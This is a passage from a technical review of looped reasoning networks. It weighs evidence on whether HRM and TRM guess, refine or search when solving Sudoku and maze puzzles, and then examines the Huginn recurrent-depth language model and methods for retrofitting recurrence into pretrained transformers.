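Two networks with the same accuracy can reach their answers in different ways, so researchers have also looked inside HRM and TRM. They have followed single puzzles from segment to segment, and deleted or swapped latent states to see how this affects the answers. In January 2026, Ren and Liu concluded that HRM is mostly guessing. Later that year, in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang concluded that it refines one answer using information about the puzzle's rules. Much of this disagreement comes from comparing results on single puzzles with averages over many. It is harder to tell whether failed runs get stuck at a wrong answer or never settle.

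### Mistakes on nearly finished puzzles

Ren and Liu tested an HRM trained on hard Sudokus on very easy ones, made by blanking one row or just one cell of a finished grid. HRM often found the right answer in the first segment or two and then replaced it with a wrong one. It kept the right answer on only about 75% of these puzzles, and occasionally failed to solve a puzzle with a single blank in any segment. HRM outputs all 81 digits in every segment, so it can also get the digits supplied by the puzzle wrong.

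On hard test puzzles, the same model never lost a solution once it had found one. Ren and Liu therefore attribute the drift away from correct answers to the training data, which contains only hard puzzles. The network is trained on nearly finished grids only when its own earlier segments produce them, which happens mostly late in training. The drift also violates the fixed-point assumption behind the one-step gradient.

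Adding a copy of each training puzzle with some of the blanks filled in eliminated the failures on easy puzzles and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 59.9%. The original failures show that HRM had not learned the rules of Sudoku in a general form, since anyone who knows the rules can fill in a single blank. But they are poor evidence that HRM was guessing, because a network can make a deduction reliably on the kind of grid it trained on and unreliably elsewhere, as Bansal's maze network did when the start had several open neighbours.

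### Plateaus and jumps

The stronger argument for guessing is the pattern on hard puzzles, where HRM's error stays flat for many segments and then suddenly drops to zero. Ren and Liu plotted the latent states along the two directions in which they vary most, and found four kinds of path:

- The state reaches the solution within the first few segments.
- The state stays near one point for many segments, then jumps and solves the puzzle immediately.
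- The state wanders or oscillates, and the error stays high.
- The state settles at a fixed point that decodes to a wrong answer.

Ren and Liu infer that most segments are failed attempts to find a good latent state.

Krishna and colleagues found the same kind of jump inside a TRM with self-attention, on puzzles that it needed more than its usual 16 segments to solve. The answer state typically changed by 24% of its size in the segment before the solution and by 88% in the solving segment. For 99.3% of these puzzles, the change in the solving segment was the answer state's largest so far. The working state's largest change came at the solution in only 35% of cases.

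A jump also fits deduction in which one hard step holds up the rest. In the four-cell puzzle from the first section, the other cells follow in three easy rounds once a is known to be true. A hard Sudoku can have the same structure, with one difficult deduction followed by dozens of simple ones. An HRM segment has 24 layers, which might be enough to complete all the simple deductions. The readout might show no progress while the model works on the difficult one. The plateaus are therefore good evidence against steady refinement of the visible grid, but they can't rule out steady progress in the latent state.

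### What an average curve hides

HRM's average error over all test puzzles falls smoothly from segment to segment, even though its error on single puzzles does not. To see how, consider a hypothetical model with a 5% chance of solving each remaining puzzle in each segment. By the first section's formula for independent guesses, it would solve 56% of the puzzles in 16 segments.

Suppose also that every unsolved grid has exactly 20 wrong cells. Each grid then has either 20 wrong cells or none, but the average is 20 × 0.95^t, which falls from 19.0 after the first segment to 8.8 after the sixteenth. On a graph of this average, it looks as if the model corrects a cell or so at a time.

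Real models do not have a constant chance of success. Krishna and colleagues' figures for their TRM with self-attention imply an average chance of about 5.4% per segment over the first 16 segments. For the puzzles still unsolved, the chance fell to about 0.9% per segment between the 17th and the 62nd, and to about 0.2% from then to the 512th. It would not fall like this if the model were making independent guesses with the same chance on every puzzle. Either some puzzles are much harder for the network than others, or its later attempts mostly repeat its earlier ones.

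### Rival attractors and the conflict count

Ren and Liu found two competing attractors, which are states that nearby states move towards, in puzzles where HRM stalls before succeeding. One decodes to the solution and the other is spurious. When they started HRM closer to the correct attractor, it solved the puzzle in one or two segments. When they started it closer to the spurious one, it stayed there for many segments or permanently. HRM normally starts every puzzle from the same state, so on this account it settles into whichever attractor it reaches first.

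To explain why a wrong answer would attract the state, they defined a count of broken rules that does not depend on knowing the solution:

E = Σᵤ Σ_d max(0, n(d, u) − 1)

Here u runs over the 27 rows, columns and boxes, d runs over the digits 1 to 9, and n(d, u) is how often digit d occurs in u. A row with three 4s adds 2 to the count. A full grid has E = 0 only if no digit repeats anywhere it shouldn't. (The count ignores the given digits, so a legal grid that overwrote one of them would also score zero.)

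A grid with a low count can still be hard to improve. Suppose two neighbouring cells in the same row and box should contain 4 and 7 but have them swapped, while every other cell is right. The row and the box still have each digit once, but each of the two columns has a repeat, so E = 2. Correcting only the first cell puts a 4 in both, which leaves repeats in the row, the box and the second column, so E rises to 3. Correcting the second cell as well brings E to 0. No change to a single cell lowers E below 2, so this grid is a local minimum, but a shallow one, because E has to rise by only 1 before it can fall to 0.

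HRM can change many cells at once, so it does not have to follow that route. But Ren and Liu found a similar shape when they decoded states along the straight line from the spurious attractor to the correct one. E rose slightly and then fell to zero. A process that always moved towards fewer conflicts would stay at the spurious attractor.

They warn that it would be "premature" to say that HRM minimises this count of conflicts. The caution is justified because training rewards correct cells, and grids with many correct cells tend to have few conflicts, so the count could be low near an attractor even if nothing in the network computes it. Showing that HRM uses such a count would require changing any internal record of conflicts in the network and seeing whether its next answer changed.

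### Whether extra attempts reveal guessing

If HRM guesses, more guesses should help it solve more puzzles. Ren and Liu got more attempts in two ways. They swapped the digits of each puzzle consistently (every 1 becomes a 5, say) to make nine equivalent versions, and they used ten checkpoints, copies of the network saved at different points in training. A program discarded the runs in which the halting head never signalled a stop, then took a majority vote among the rest.

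| Version of HRM | Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|
| Original | 55.0% |
| Ten checkpoints | 64.2% |
| Relabelled digits | 73.2% |
| Checkpoints and relabelling | 85.4% |
| Mixed training data | 59.9% |
| Mixed data and checkpoints | 79.3% |
| Mixed data and relabelling | 78.4% |
| All three | 96.9% |

Swapping digits throughout a puzzle leaves its logic unchanged, so a solver that followed general rules would solve either every version or none. HRM's success depends on the arbitrary choice of digits, but this could be due to a gap in what it has learned. If it can spot a certain pattern in 3s but not in 7s, relabelling will help it even if it isn't guessing.

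The size of the gain is also evidence against a simple version of the guessing account. If each run were an independent guess with a 55% chance of success, at least one of nine runs would succeed on 99.9% of puzzles, but relabelling alone raised accuracy to only 73.2%. The model halts on wrong answers rarely enough that the vote should seldom have missed a correct run, so this HRM must fail on many puzzles whichever digits they use.

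Ren and Liu found that HRM solves most mazes in the first few segments or not at all, and that spurious attractors rarely cause its failures on them. Voting among ten checkpoints still raised its accuracy on Maze-Hard from 74.5% to 92.1%, while swapping the start and finish raised it only to 76.7%. Gains from voting are therefore not a specific sign of guessing, because they can be this large where long plateaus hardly occur. Combining networks that make different mistakes also improves most other kinds of classifier.

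*Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning* (Corbett, Sood and colleagues) describes single and multiple runs in one framework, where an ordinary run is the special case with one latent path and no noise. The method adds noise to propose neighbouring paths and uses the model's existing halting head to judge them, much as the noisy version of TRM does.

### Deleting and swapping the two states

Rodrigues and Kang ran all 16 segments of Sapient's released HRM and set the high-level or low-level state to zero, froze it, or replaced it with the state from another puzzle. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of correct cells for Sudoku and in the share of outputs with a valid path from start to finish for mazes.

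| Intervention | Sudoku, high-level | Sudoku, low-level | Maze, high-level | Maze, low-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero in every segment | −19.3 | −19.3 | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Zero in one segment, largest loss | −26.0 | under 1 | −38.5 | −4.5 |
| Another puzzle's state, fifth segment | −60.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −43.2 |

In Sudoku, the high-level state holds the answer. Replacing it with another puzzle's high-level state pulled the output towards that puzzle, and even overwrote some of the given digits. Swapping the low-level state had almost no effect, because the network can rebuild the low-level state from the high-level state and the input.

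In mazes, the roles of the two states change, so the names "high-level" and "low-level" do not determine what each state does. Swapping in the low-level state from another maze ruined 43–56% of the paths from the fifth segment onwards, while swapping in the high-level state did little harm until the last segment. The low-level state therefore seems to hold the route in progress, and the high-level state matters most for producing the output. Setting the low-level state to zero in a single segment was nearly harmless, presumably because HRM can recompute a missing route from the maze more easily than it can discard a wrong one.

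Rodrigues and Kang base their case for refinement on how these effects change across segments. Zeroing the high-level Sudoku state lowered accuracy by 6.8 points in the first segment and 26.0 in the last. Freezing the state reduced accuracy by 9.1 points when the freeze began at the second segment, but by only 2.0 when it began at the fifth. Moving a later state into an earlier segment of the same puzzle raised accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points, and moving an earlier state into a later segment lowered it by 0.2 to 0.6.

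These results are all averages over 1,000 puzzles, so the illustration with 20 wrong cells applies to them too. If HRM solved puzzles in sudden jumps, later states would still be better on average, because more of the puzzles would be finished. Freezing the state later would also do less harm, because fewer solutions would remain to be found. The experiments show where the answer is and that later states contain better answers. They are consistent with the plateaus that Ren and Liu saw on single puzzles, and they don't show that any one grid improves gradually.

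In mazes, the share of valid paths rose from 24.7% after the first segment to 88.7% after the second, then levelled off near 93%. Because so little improvement remains after the second segment, an account based on Sudoku, whether it involves guessing or refinement, has little to explain in mazes.

### Constraints that a probe can read

Search needs some internal sign that a candidate is bad. Rodrigues and Kang trained linear probes to predict, from each Sudoku cell's vector, whether its current digit was repeated in its row, column or box. After the last segment, the probes were right 87–88% of the time. Other probes predicted with up to 95.7% accuracy whether a maze output contained a valid path.

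A probe for whether HRM had filled a Sudoku cell correctly scored 82.5%, but always answering "correct" would score about 80%, because HRM gets about that share of cells right. The probes for broken rules should also be compared with always giving the most common answer, since many cells break no rule.

The next step was to remove what the probes had found. For a probe with direction w (scaled to length 1), Rodrigues and Kang replaced each vector z with

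z − (z · w) w

which deletes the part of z that lies along w and leaves the rest. If HRM relied on that direction to notice a conflict, removing it should have damaged the answers. It did no more damage than removing a random direction.

This experiment came closer than any other to blocking the signal of a broken rule in HRM, and its result does not support the idea that HRM searches. It is only weak evidence against that idea, though, because each vector has 512 numbers and the network could record a conflict in many overlapping ways, so that deleting one direction leaves the others intact. Retraining the same probe from a different random start gave a somewhat different direction, which suggests such overlap.

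Rodrigues and Kang also tried sparse autoencoders, which re-express a vector as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4. When they trained an HRM with gradients through all the updates in a segment, removing either set lowered accuracy by 29.6 points, so the one-step gradient does not explain why the two sets matter about equally. Whatever HRM uses to solve puzzles appears to be spread widely across its state.

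HRM's output layer decodes the low-level state to nonsense, as Jolicoeur-Martineau found, but a trained probe could read a cell's current digit from that state with 90.9% accuracy after the last segment. The state may therefore still contain a draft of the answer.

The readout also contains some information about alternatives, since it scores every digit for each blank. Krishna and colleagues used a backtracking program to search only the combinations of a TRM's highest-scoring digits for each blank. Keeping two or three digits per blank hardly increased the share of puzzles solved, while keeping four raised it by 22.3 percentage points. In nearly all the failed puzzles, then, at least one blank's correct digit ranked fourth or lower. The failures therefore don't seem to come from narrowing each cell to two close candidates and picking the wrong one.

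### How far a change spreads

In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) asked how far one cell's effect reaches. They added random noise to one cell's vector, let the model continue, and measured how much every other vector changed. Their score is the share of the total change that falls within a chosen neighbourhood, which for Sudoku is the cell's 3 × 3 box. A box has nine of the 81 cells, so an even spread would give a score of 0.11.

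Within the high-level state, the score was 0.37 for HRM and 0.19 for TRM. In mazes, the neighbourhood was the cell and its immediate neighbours on the path. TRM's score there was 0.58 within a cycle, compared with 0.03 by chance, but only 0.04 from one cycle to the next. A single update of TRM's answer state therefore acts mostly on nearby cells, and repeated updates carry the effects across the maze.

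The local movement of information undermines the idea that a high-level state plans globally while a low-level state handles details. It also fits a solver that passes deductions from cell to cell. But a searching network would need to spread information in the same way, because an assumption in one cell has to reach the cell where it causes a contradiction. Locality describes only how information moves, so it is not enough to distinguish between guessing, refinement and search.

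The choice of neighbourhood matters too. A Sudoku cell shares a constraint with 20 others, only eight of which are in its box, so a disturbance that travelled along its row and column would count as non-local even if it followed the rules exactly.

### Stuck or still moving

The studies of failed runs conflict. Ren and Liu consider spurious fixed points the central factor limiting HRM's accuracy. Rodrigues and Kang tracked HRM's high-level state, averaged over cells, on 93 solved and 107 failed Sudokus. The state's change per segment shrank from about 3.0 to 0.09 on solved puzzles, while on failed ones the state kept oscillating. Rodrigues and Kang describe this as a quantitative counterpart to the spurious attractors, but an oscillating state has not reached a fixed point. It looks more like the wandering failures in Ren and Liu's classification.

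TRM behaves in a similar way. Krishna and colleagues found that its state was still changing strongly after 512 segments on the puzzles it had not solved, which were no harder than the rest by the data set's ratings. On solved puzzles, the state settled. The model with self-attention solved 875 puzzles at some point, and it kept the solution on 859 of them and lost it only temporarily on the other 16. HRM lost correct answers on grids with almost no blanks, but this is compatible with TRM's results, since those grids were unlike anything in HRM's training data.

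HRM's loop is deterministic, which also limits what Ren and Liu's plots can show. A state close to a stable fixed point will only move closer. So when HRM stays near a wrong answer for several segments and then leaves, it can't have been at a stable fixed point. The plots wouldn't show how it left, because they cover only two directions. In Rodrigues and Kang's Sudoku data, the top two directions accounted for just 57% of the variation.

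*Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (Lai, Bao and colleagues, 2026) attributes the delays to saddle points, which fits these escapes better. Saddle points attract nearby states along some directions and repel them along others. A state approaches a saddle, slows down, and eventually leaves along a repelling direction. In a looped Sudoku model related to HRM, states near saddles decoded to almost correct grids with repeated digits. In mazes, they decoded to routes with dead ends.

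Two nearly identical starting states can leave a saddle on different sides and then take very different routes. On hard puzzles, Lai and colleagues found that a tiny change in the starting state could lengthen the run by orders of magnitude, even though both runs reached the same solution. With a limit of 16 segments, such a delay would turn a success into a failure. This gives some support to the guessing account, because the time a solution takes can depend on details unrelated to the puzzle.

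They also observed saddles forming as a small looped transformer learned to solve eight equations in eight unknowns, where each unknown is 0, 1 or 2 and arithmetic is modulo 3. Each problem has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible answers. Early in training, the loop had many stable fixed points, most of them wrong, and the state moved to a nearby one. After about 150,000 training steps, accuracy rose abruptly because the wrong fixed points had become saddles, which the state could leave.

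Such a loop partly tests its answers, but it is still unclear whether the state leaves a wrong grid because of the particular rule the grid breaks or because training has made most states unstable. *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search*, a 2026 workshop paper on TRM, has "search" in its title, but a model can move among attractors without comparing candidates.

Some trained models have wrong answers that are truly stable. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) examines small networks trained on 4 × 4 Sudokus. It gives computer-assisted proofs, for 51 selected cases, that changing the input removes a wrong attracting fixed point. In at least 11 cases, the network still went on to a wrong answer after the change. The researchers deliberately looked for such fixed points, so these cases don't show how common they are.

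Researchers have also tried to train the models to be more stable, with conflicting results. Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, rewrote the loop as a differential equation and added training penalties that push the state towards a stable equilibrium. Their model scored 93.7% on Sudoku-Extreme with 5 million weights, and 85.4% with only 260,000. But Dillon (2026), in *Speed is Confidence*, found that penalising the change between successive TRM states lowered accuracy to about 65%. Es'kin and Smorkalov's model included several other changes, so its score does not isolate the effect of stability. Dillon's penalty applied whether or not the answer was right, and a loop that settles too early may stop at a wrong answer.

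Even a solved state is not stable in every direction, so comparing it to a ball resting at the bottom of a bowl is too simple. Krishna and colleagues slightly perturbed solved TRM states in the direction that the next update would amplify most. In the model with self-attention, the disturbance first grew about 28-fold, then shrank to roughly a tenth of its original size within 16 segments. In the model without attention, it was still nearly twice its original size at that point.

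### Fast answers are usually right

The halting head provides further evidence of how well the models detect whether their own answers are correct. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) reports how often it stops on a wrong grid across the full Sudoku-Extreme test set. HRM's head stopped the loop early on 54.5% of puzzles, and 0.62% of those answers were wrong. TRM's head stopped it early on 85.8%, and 2.37% of those answers were wrong.

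Dillon used the timing of these stops to choose between runs. Three TRMs each worked on four rotated versions of a puzzle, and the system accepted the answer from whichever of the 12 runs halted first. This solved 97.2% of puzzles, compared with 91.5% when Dillon averaged the predictions of all 12. The accepted answer was right 99.2% of the time when the first halt came in the first segment, but 78% of the time when it took eight segments or more.

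The last two figures partly compare easy puzzles with hard ones, so they don't show that speed itself makes an answer more reliable. Choosing among runs on the same puzzle is a better test, and the first run to halt was usually right. But a run halts when its head's estimate is high enough, so choosing the first to halt may only be another way of using that estimate, which the noisy version of TRM also uses.

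Halting time also rose with the number of steps a conventional backtracking solver needed (correlation 0.61 for an ordinary TRM). Pure chance would not produce this pattern, but deduction or search could, and so could guessing if harder puzzles have fewer good starting points.

Dillon found that for 89% of the puzzles TRM failed, it solved at least one of eight versions with the digits relabelled, and concluded that most failures come from an unlucky choice of version rather than a lack of ability. Some of the supporting figures are inconsistent. The analysis covers 2,037 failures, but a model with 85.5% accuracy should have failed on more than 5,500 of the 38,400 test puzzles. Dillon also writes that failed grids typically have one to three wrong cells, but the average accuracies imply about 30.

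That left 217 puzzles that no relabelling solved. Dillon attributes these failures to a need for trial and error, and says TRM cannot do this because it has no way to undo an early commitment. The unsolved puzzles did have fewer obvious starting points, averaging 3.1 cells that allowed only one digit, compared with 12.3 in solved puzzles. But TRM solves most of Sudoku-Extreme, and conventional solvers need trial and error for most of those puzzles. TRM may be doing something equivalent or making stronger deductions.

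## Huginn, a language model with an adjustable number of passes

Huginn, which Geiping and colleagues released in February 2025, applies recurrent depth to language. The puzzle models fill in one complete grid, which researchers can check against a short list of rules, but Huginn predicts text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and most text has no such rules. It has 3.5 billion weights, was trained on about 800 billion tokens, and lets the user choose the number of passes. More passes make it much better at mathematics and code. They help less on simpler tasks, where performance levels off sooner.

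### Architecture

Huginn has three groups of layers. Two opening layers, P, turn the text x into vectors e. A four-layer block, R, updates the latent state s, and two closing layers, C, turn the final state into probabilities p for the next token:

e = P(x)

s(0) = random noise

s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)) for i = 1, …, r

p = C(s(r))

At 32 passes, Huginn has an effective depth of 132 layers. It repeats only the middle layers because earlier studies of ordinary transformers found that the first and last layers are specialised, while the middle ones are largely interchangeable.

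Each pass first concatenates e and the current state, then uses a matrix to shrink the result back to the state's width. This makes Huginn a re-read loop, so the state doesn't have to preserve the prompt.

The random start encourages path independence, the property that Anil and colleagues linked to better use of extra passes. The correct next token stays the same whatever the starting noise, so the block has to learn updates that work from any starting point. Geiping and colleagues also tried adding fresh noise at every pass, but this did not help in early tests. Giving the block the pass number interfered with path independence, and the resulting models could not extrapolate to more passes.

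### Training with a random number of passes

For each training batch, the program draws the number of passes r in two steps:

τ ~ Normal(log 32 − σ²/2, σ), with σ = 0.5

r ~ Poisson(e^τ) + 1

The first step picks a rate, and the second picks a whole number near it. A typical draw is just under 30 passes, but about 5% of batches get more than 64, and fewer than 2% get eight or fewer. Huginn therefore learns to give a usable readout over a wide range of depths. Ouro's developers, by contrast, trained it with at most four passes, and *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that Ouro's benchmark scores fall when it runs more than four.

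Backpropagation covers only the last eight passes, but the opening layers still learn from every batch because their output enters each of those passes.

Two attempts at the full-scale run failed. In the first, the block mixed information between positions until every token had the same state. In the second, the model learned early to ignore the incoming state, so it predicted text equally well with one pass or 32. Changes to the normalisation of each layer and a lower learning rate fixed this in the third run, which used 4,096 graphics processors on the Frontier supercomputer.

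### Accuracy by number of passes

The table shows Huginn's accuracy on four multiple-choice tests. SciQ and ARC-Easy contain science questions (this ARC is unrelated to ARC-AGI), MMLU has exam questions from many subjects, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell which of two nouns a sentence refers to. Random guessing would score 50% on WinoGrande and 25% on the others.

| Passes | SciQ | ARC-Easy | MMLU | WinoGrande |
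|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1% | 34.9% | 23.6% | 49.4% |
| 4 | 84.8% | 57.2% | 23.3% | 55.2% |
| 8 | 91.5% | 66.1% | 24.9% | 55.6% |
| 16 | 93.6% | 68.4% | 29.2% | 57.8% |
| 32 | 93.5% | 69.9% | 31.4% | 59.4% |

SciQ, which mostly tests recall, levels off first. MMLU stays at chance for eight passes and then rises slowly.

Results on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation for a short text, are harder to interpret. Geiping and colleagues say the score nearly peaks at eight passes, yet in their main results it jumps from 48.7% at 16 passes to 65.2% at 32. On OpenBookQA, another science test, the scores fall from 26.8% at one pass to 18.6% at four, then reach 38.8% at 32. The most likely explanation is that these figures mix two scoring rules, one of which corrects for the length of each option.

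Huginn benefits from more passes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, than on HellaSwag. It solves none of the GSM8K problems with one pass and 42.1% with 32. Its error in predicting ordinary text levels off at about 16 passes, and *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) reports that the error falls by only about 0.001 more by the 32nd.

The 42.1% score also depends on written reasoning. The prompt contained eight worked examples, so Huginn wrote out its steps and ran the loop for every token. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that extra passes alone improved GSM8K scores only slightly, and much less than written reasoning did.

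The low end of these curves overstates the loop's contribution, because Huginn rarely ran for so few passes in training. Geiping and colleagues trained a second model with the same layers and data that always used a single pass. After 180 billion tokens, this model scored 46.4% on ARC-Easy, while Huginn at the same stage scored 34.0% with one pass and 53.6% with 32. Training for a single pass therefore closes much of the gap between Huginn's one-pass and 32-pass scores.

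The number of useful passes also depends on the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, a harder version of ARC-Easy, accuracy levels off after 8 to 12 passes if the prompt contains only the question. With one solved example, it levels off at about 20 passes, and with 25 to 50 examples, at about 32. Because the candidate answers are the same in each case, the extra passes seem to serve more to combine information from the longer prompt than to extend a search among the answers.

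The results for addition are less regular. When the numbers have one digit, accuracy rises steadily with more passes. With two or three digits, Huginn succeeds with any consistency only beyond 16 passes, and more passes don't always improve accuracy. Each accuracy figure is an average over only 50 problems, so chance may explain some of the irregularity.

### What "equivalent to 50 billion parameters" measures

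According to the original abstract, Huginn can improve "up to a computation load equivalent to 50 billion parameters", which refers to computation per token. The repeated block has about 1.5 billion parameters, and the opening and closing layers have another 1.5 billion. At 32 passes, Huginn does about as much arithmetic as an ordinary model with 1.5 + 32 × 1.5 = 49.5 billion parameters. Its training computation was closer to that of a 32-billion-parameter model, because backpropagation skips most passes. Geiping and colleagues left the 50-billion comparison out of the abstract of the version published at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025.

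Repeating a block adds less ability than adding new ones. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 small models with 1, 2, 4 or 8 passes, all with the same effective depth, and fitted this formula to their prediction error L:

L = E + A · (N₁ + r^φ · N₂)^−α + B · D^−β

N₁ is the number of weights used once, N₂ the number in the loop and D the number of training tokens, while E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. An extra pass would be worth as much as a new block if φ were 1, and nothing if φ were 0. The best fit was φ = 0.46, so four passes are worth about 1.9 separate blocks (4^0.46). In the paper's example, a looped model with 410 million weights performs like an ordinary one with 580 million but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

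If the same exponent held at 32 passes, Huginn would be equivalent to an ordinary model with about 9 billion weights. Backpropagating through only half of the passes lowered the exponent, φ, to 0.38, which would reduce the estimate to about 7 billion. These estimates are only illustrative, because the formula covers far fewer than 32 passes and applies to text prediction. On mathematical word problems, Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models.

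### Comparison with fixed-depth models

Huginn's scores are also closer to those of a 7-billion-parameter model than to those of a 50-billion-parameter one. The table compares Huginn at 32 passes with ordinary models whose training data is public.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 0.8 trillion | 69.9% | 65.2% | 31.4% | 42.1% |
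| Pythia | 12 billion | 0.3 trillion | 63.2% | 66.7% | 24.0% | 4.6% |
| OLMo | 7 billion | 2.5 trillion | 68.8% | 75.5% | 28.4% | 7.3% |
| OLMo, July 2024 | 7 billion | 2.75 trillion | 74.3% | 77.8% | 50.2% | 28.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 4 trillion | 82.8% | 80.5% | 60.6% | 66.2% |

The wide gap on GSM8K between Huginn and the first OLMo combines any effect of looping with differences in training. Huginn's training data was heavy in code and mathematics, and included GSM8K-style problems with solutions. OLMo's score quadrupled between its first version and July 2024 without a loop. Huginn also had a disadvantage, because its developers never lowered the learning rate at the end of training, a step that usually improves a model.

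The single-pass twin is a better comparison because it was trained on the same data. After 180 billion training tokens each, Huginn solved 10.2% of GSM8K and the twin 2.2%. Huginn's advantage was 11.5 percentage points on HellaSwag but only 2.2 on ARC-Challenge, although Geiping and colleagues describe it as especially pronounced on harder tasks such as ARC-Challenge. The twin did far less computation per token, so the experiment shows the extra passes help, but not that they help more than extra layers would.

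Geiping and colleagues also suggest that Huginn is weaker at storing facts and stronger at reasoning about what is in its prompt. They cite its OpenBookQA score, which rose by 11 percentage points when the prompt supplied a relevant fact. Pythia gained 12.6 points from the same help, so this test doesn't show that Huginn is unusually good at using information in its prompt.

### Stopping early on single tokens

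Huginn can use a different number of passes for each token, although in training every token in a text got the same number. After each pass, a program compares the new next-token probabilities with those from the pass before. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is below 0.0005, the loop stops and the model writes the token. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Huginn scored 5.56 with this rule and 5.66 with a fixed 32 passes, a difference well within the standard error of about 0.4.

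When a token stops early, later tokens that run more passes use its last available state in place of the missing ones. This works without retraining because every pass uses the same weights, so states from different passes are compatible. Starting each token from the previous token's final state, instead of from noise, saves another one or two passes.

Early stopping ends the loop once the prediction stops changing, even if the prediction is wrong. The halting head in HRM and TRM instead estimates whether the answer is right. The number of passes is also not a simple measure of difficulty. Huginn took an average of 3.5 more passes on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics.

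### Orbits in latent space

Geiping and colleagues also plotted how the state of individual tokens moves from pass to pass, using the few directions in which the states vary most. They describe three patterns:

- Many tokens, especially simple ones, approach a fixed point.
- Some go round in orbits. One was the "3" in a question about someone who makes a three-egg omelette every morning.
- A few drift steadily in one direction. One was "wronged" in a request for help with making a bomb.

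Geiping and colleagues suggest that orbits may help with arithmetic, since other researchers had found periodic patterns in transformers trained to do sums. Huginn's orbits also occur on words such as "makes" and "thinks", which shape the structure of a reply. The team also suggests that a steady drift could let the model count its passes. These are guesses based on a handful of examples, and the team did not alter an orbit to see whether the answer changed.

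When Huginn was restarted from different noise, each plotted token's state returned to the same fixed point, orbit or drift. As with Anil's path-independent networks, this is evidence against repeated guessing but not against search. A state can also orbit without changing the answer, as in the maze networks whose states alternated between two points while the readout stayed correct. Later measurements in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) also put Huginn among models whose state doesn't settle.

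### Converting an ordinary model

Training Huginn from scratch was expensive. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (McLeish, Li and colleagues, November 2025) showed how to turn a pretrained model into a looped one. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its result to a running vector instead of replacing it, so all layers read and write vectors in roughly the same format. The method relies on this shared format, which lets a block of layers take its own output as input.

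For TinyLlama, a model with 22 layers and about a billion weights, the conversion works as follows:

1. The first four layers become the opening group.
2. The next six are removed, which saves computation.
3. The following eight become the repeated block.
4. The last four become the closing group.
5. A new matrix combines the block's output with that of the opening layers before each pass.
6. Further training teaches the model to use the loop.

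Keeping the six middle layers made almost no difference to the final scores, but starting from trained layers helped a lot. McLeish and colleagues trained two small looped models on 120 billion tokens, one built from layers of Llama 3.2 and one from random weights. The model built from Llama layers scored 55.6% on HellaSwag, compared with 48.3% for the other. They estimate that the randomly initialized model would need at least 950 billion tokens to catch up.

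To save computation, training starts with few passes and gradually increases the average. At step t of a schedule lasting T steps, with a final average of R, the average is

R · (1 − √(1 − t/T)), rounded up

If R is 32, this gives 10 passes halfway through the schedule, compared with 16 for a straight-line increase. The actual number of passes still varies randomly around the average, as in Huginn. In the main experiments, the schedule covered the first three-quarters of training, so a run that ended at 32 passes averaged about 16 overall. In a separate test, training with a straight-line schedule reached a given prediction error with much less computation than training at the full average throughout.

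### Results at equal training cost

McLeish and colleagues estimate training compute as (6N₁ + 2N₂) · D, where N₁ is the number of weights the backward pass reaches, N₂ is the number used only in the forward pass, and D is the number of tokens. Both N₁ and N₂ count a weight again each time the loop uses it. For the converted TinyLlama, this gives about 36 billion operations per token at an average of 32 passes and 10.6 billion at an average of four, compared with 5.8 billion for the original model.

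They trained looped and ordinary versions of three models on the same 50 billion tokens of mathematical text. The table gives GSM8K accuracy for looped versions whose training ended at an average of 32 passes.

| Passes at test time | TinyLlama | OLMo 2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 10.4% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 24.2% | 30.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 | 39.7% | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| 8 | 45.3% | 48.6% | 48.1% |
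| 16 | 44.7% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| 32 | 45.0% | 51.6% | 49.4% |
| Ordinary version | 26.6% | 35.3% | 37.1% |

These scores are for models trained on the same amount of data, and the looped models took several times as much compute to train. At equal training compute, the looped models roughly matched the ordinary ones on small budgets and overtook them on larger ones, where the ordinary models had stopped improving. This supports looping as a way to get more from a fixed set of training text. It is weaker evidence about the best use of a large compute budget, because the ordinary runs ended after 50 billion tokens and none used as much compute as the longest looped runs.

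The size of the advantage also depends on the training data. Trained on mathematical text alone, with an average of four passes, a looped TinyLlama beat the ordinary version on GSM8K by 11 percentage points (37.9% to 26.6%). When the data also included web text and general instructions, the gap was six points (52.0% to 46.2%). The change of data raised the ordinary model's score by about 20 points, more than the loop added with either dataset.

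Removing layers also damages general language ability, so McLeish and colleagues added a "healing" phase of 26 billion tokens of web text before training on the mixture. This phase raised the looped model's ARC-Challenge score from 32.7% to 37.7% and the ordinary model's from 35.2% to 36.5%. After healing, the looped TinyLlama solved 51.2% of GSM8K, more than Huginn, with about a quarter of Huginn's weights.

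Later projects have reused the method. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) also adds passes gradually, and *Retrofitting Recurrent Vision-Language Models from Pretrained Backbones* (2026) converts models that take images as well as text.

In the GSM8K results above, at least nine-tenths of the gain over a single pass comes by the eighth pass, even though training used up to an average of 32 passes. If each pass were a fresh guess that the model could check, accuracy should have kept rising. The levelling-off fits a calculation that finishes after a few passes, or an answer that has stopped changing, whether right or wrong. McLeish and colleagues describe building models that can use additional passes to solve harder problems than those in training as an unsolved problem.

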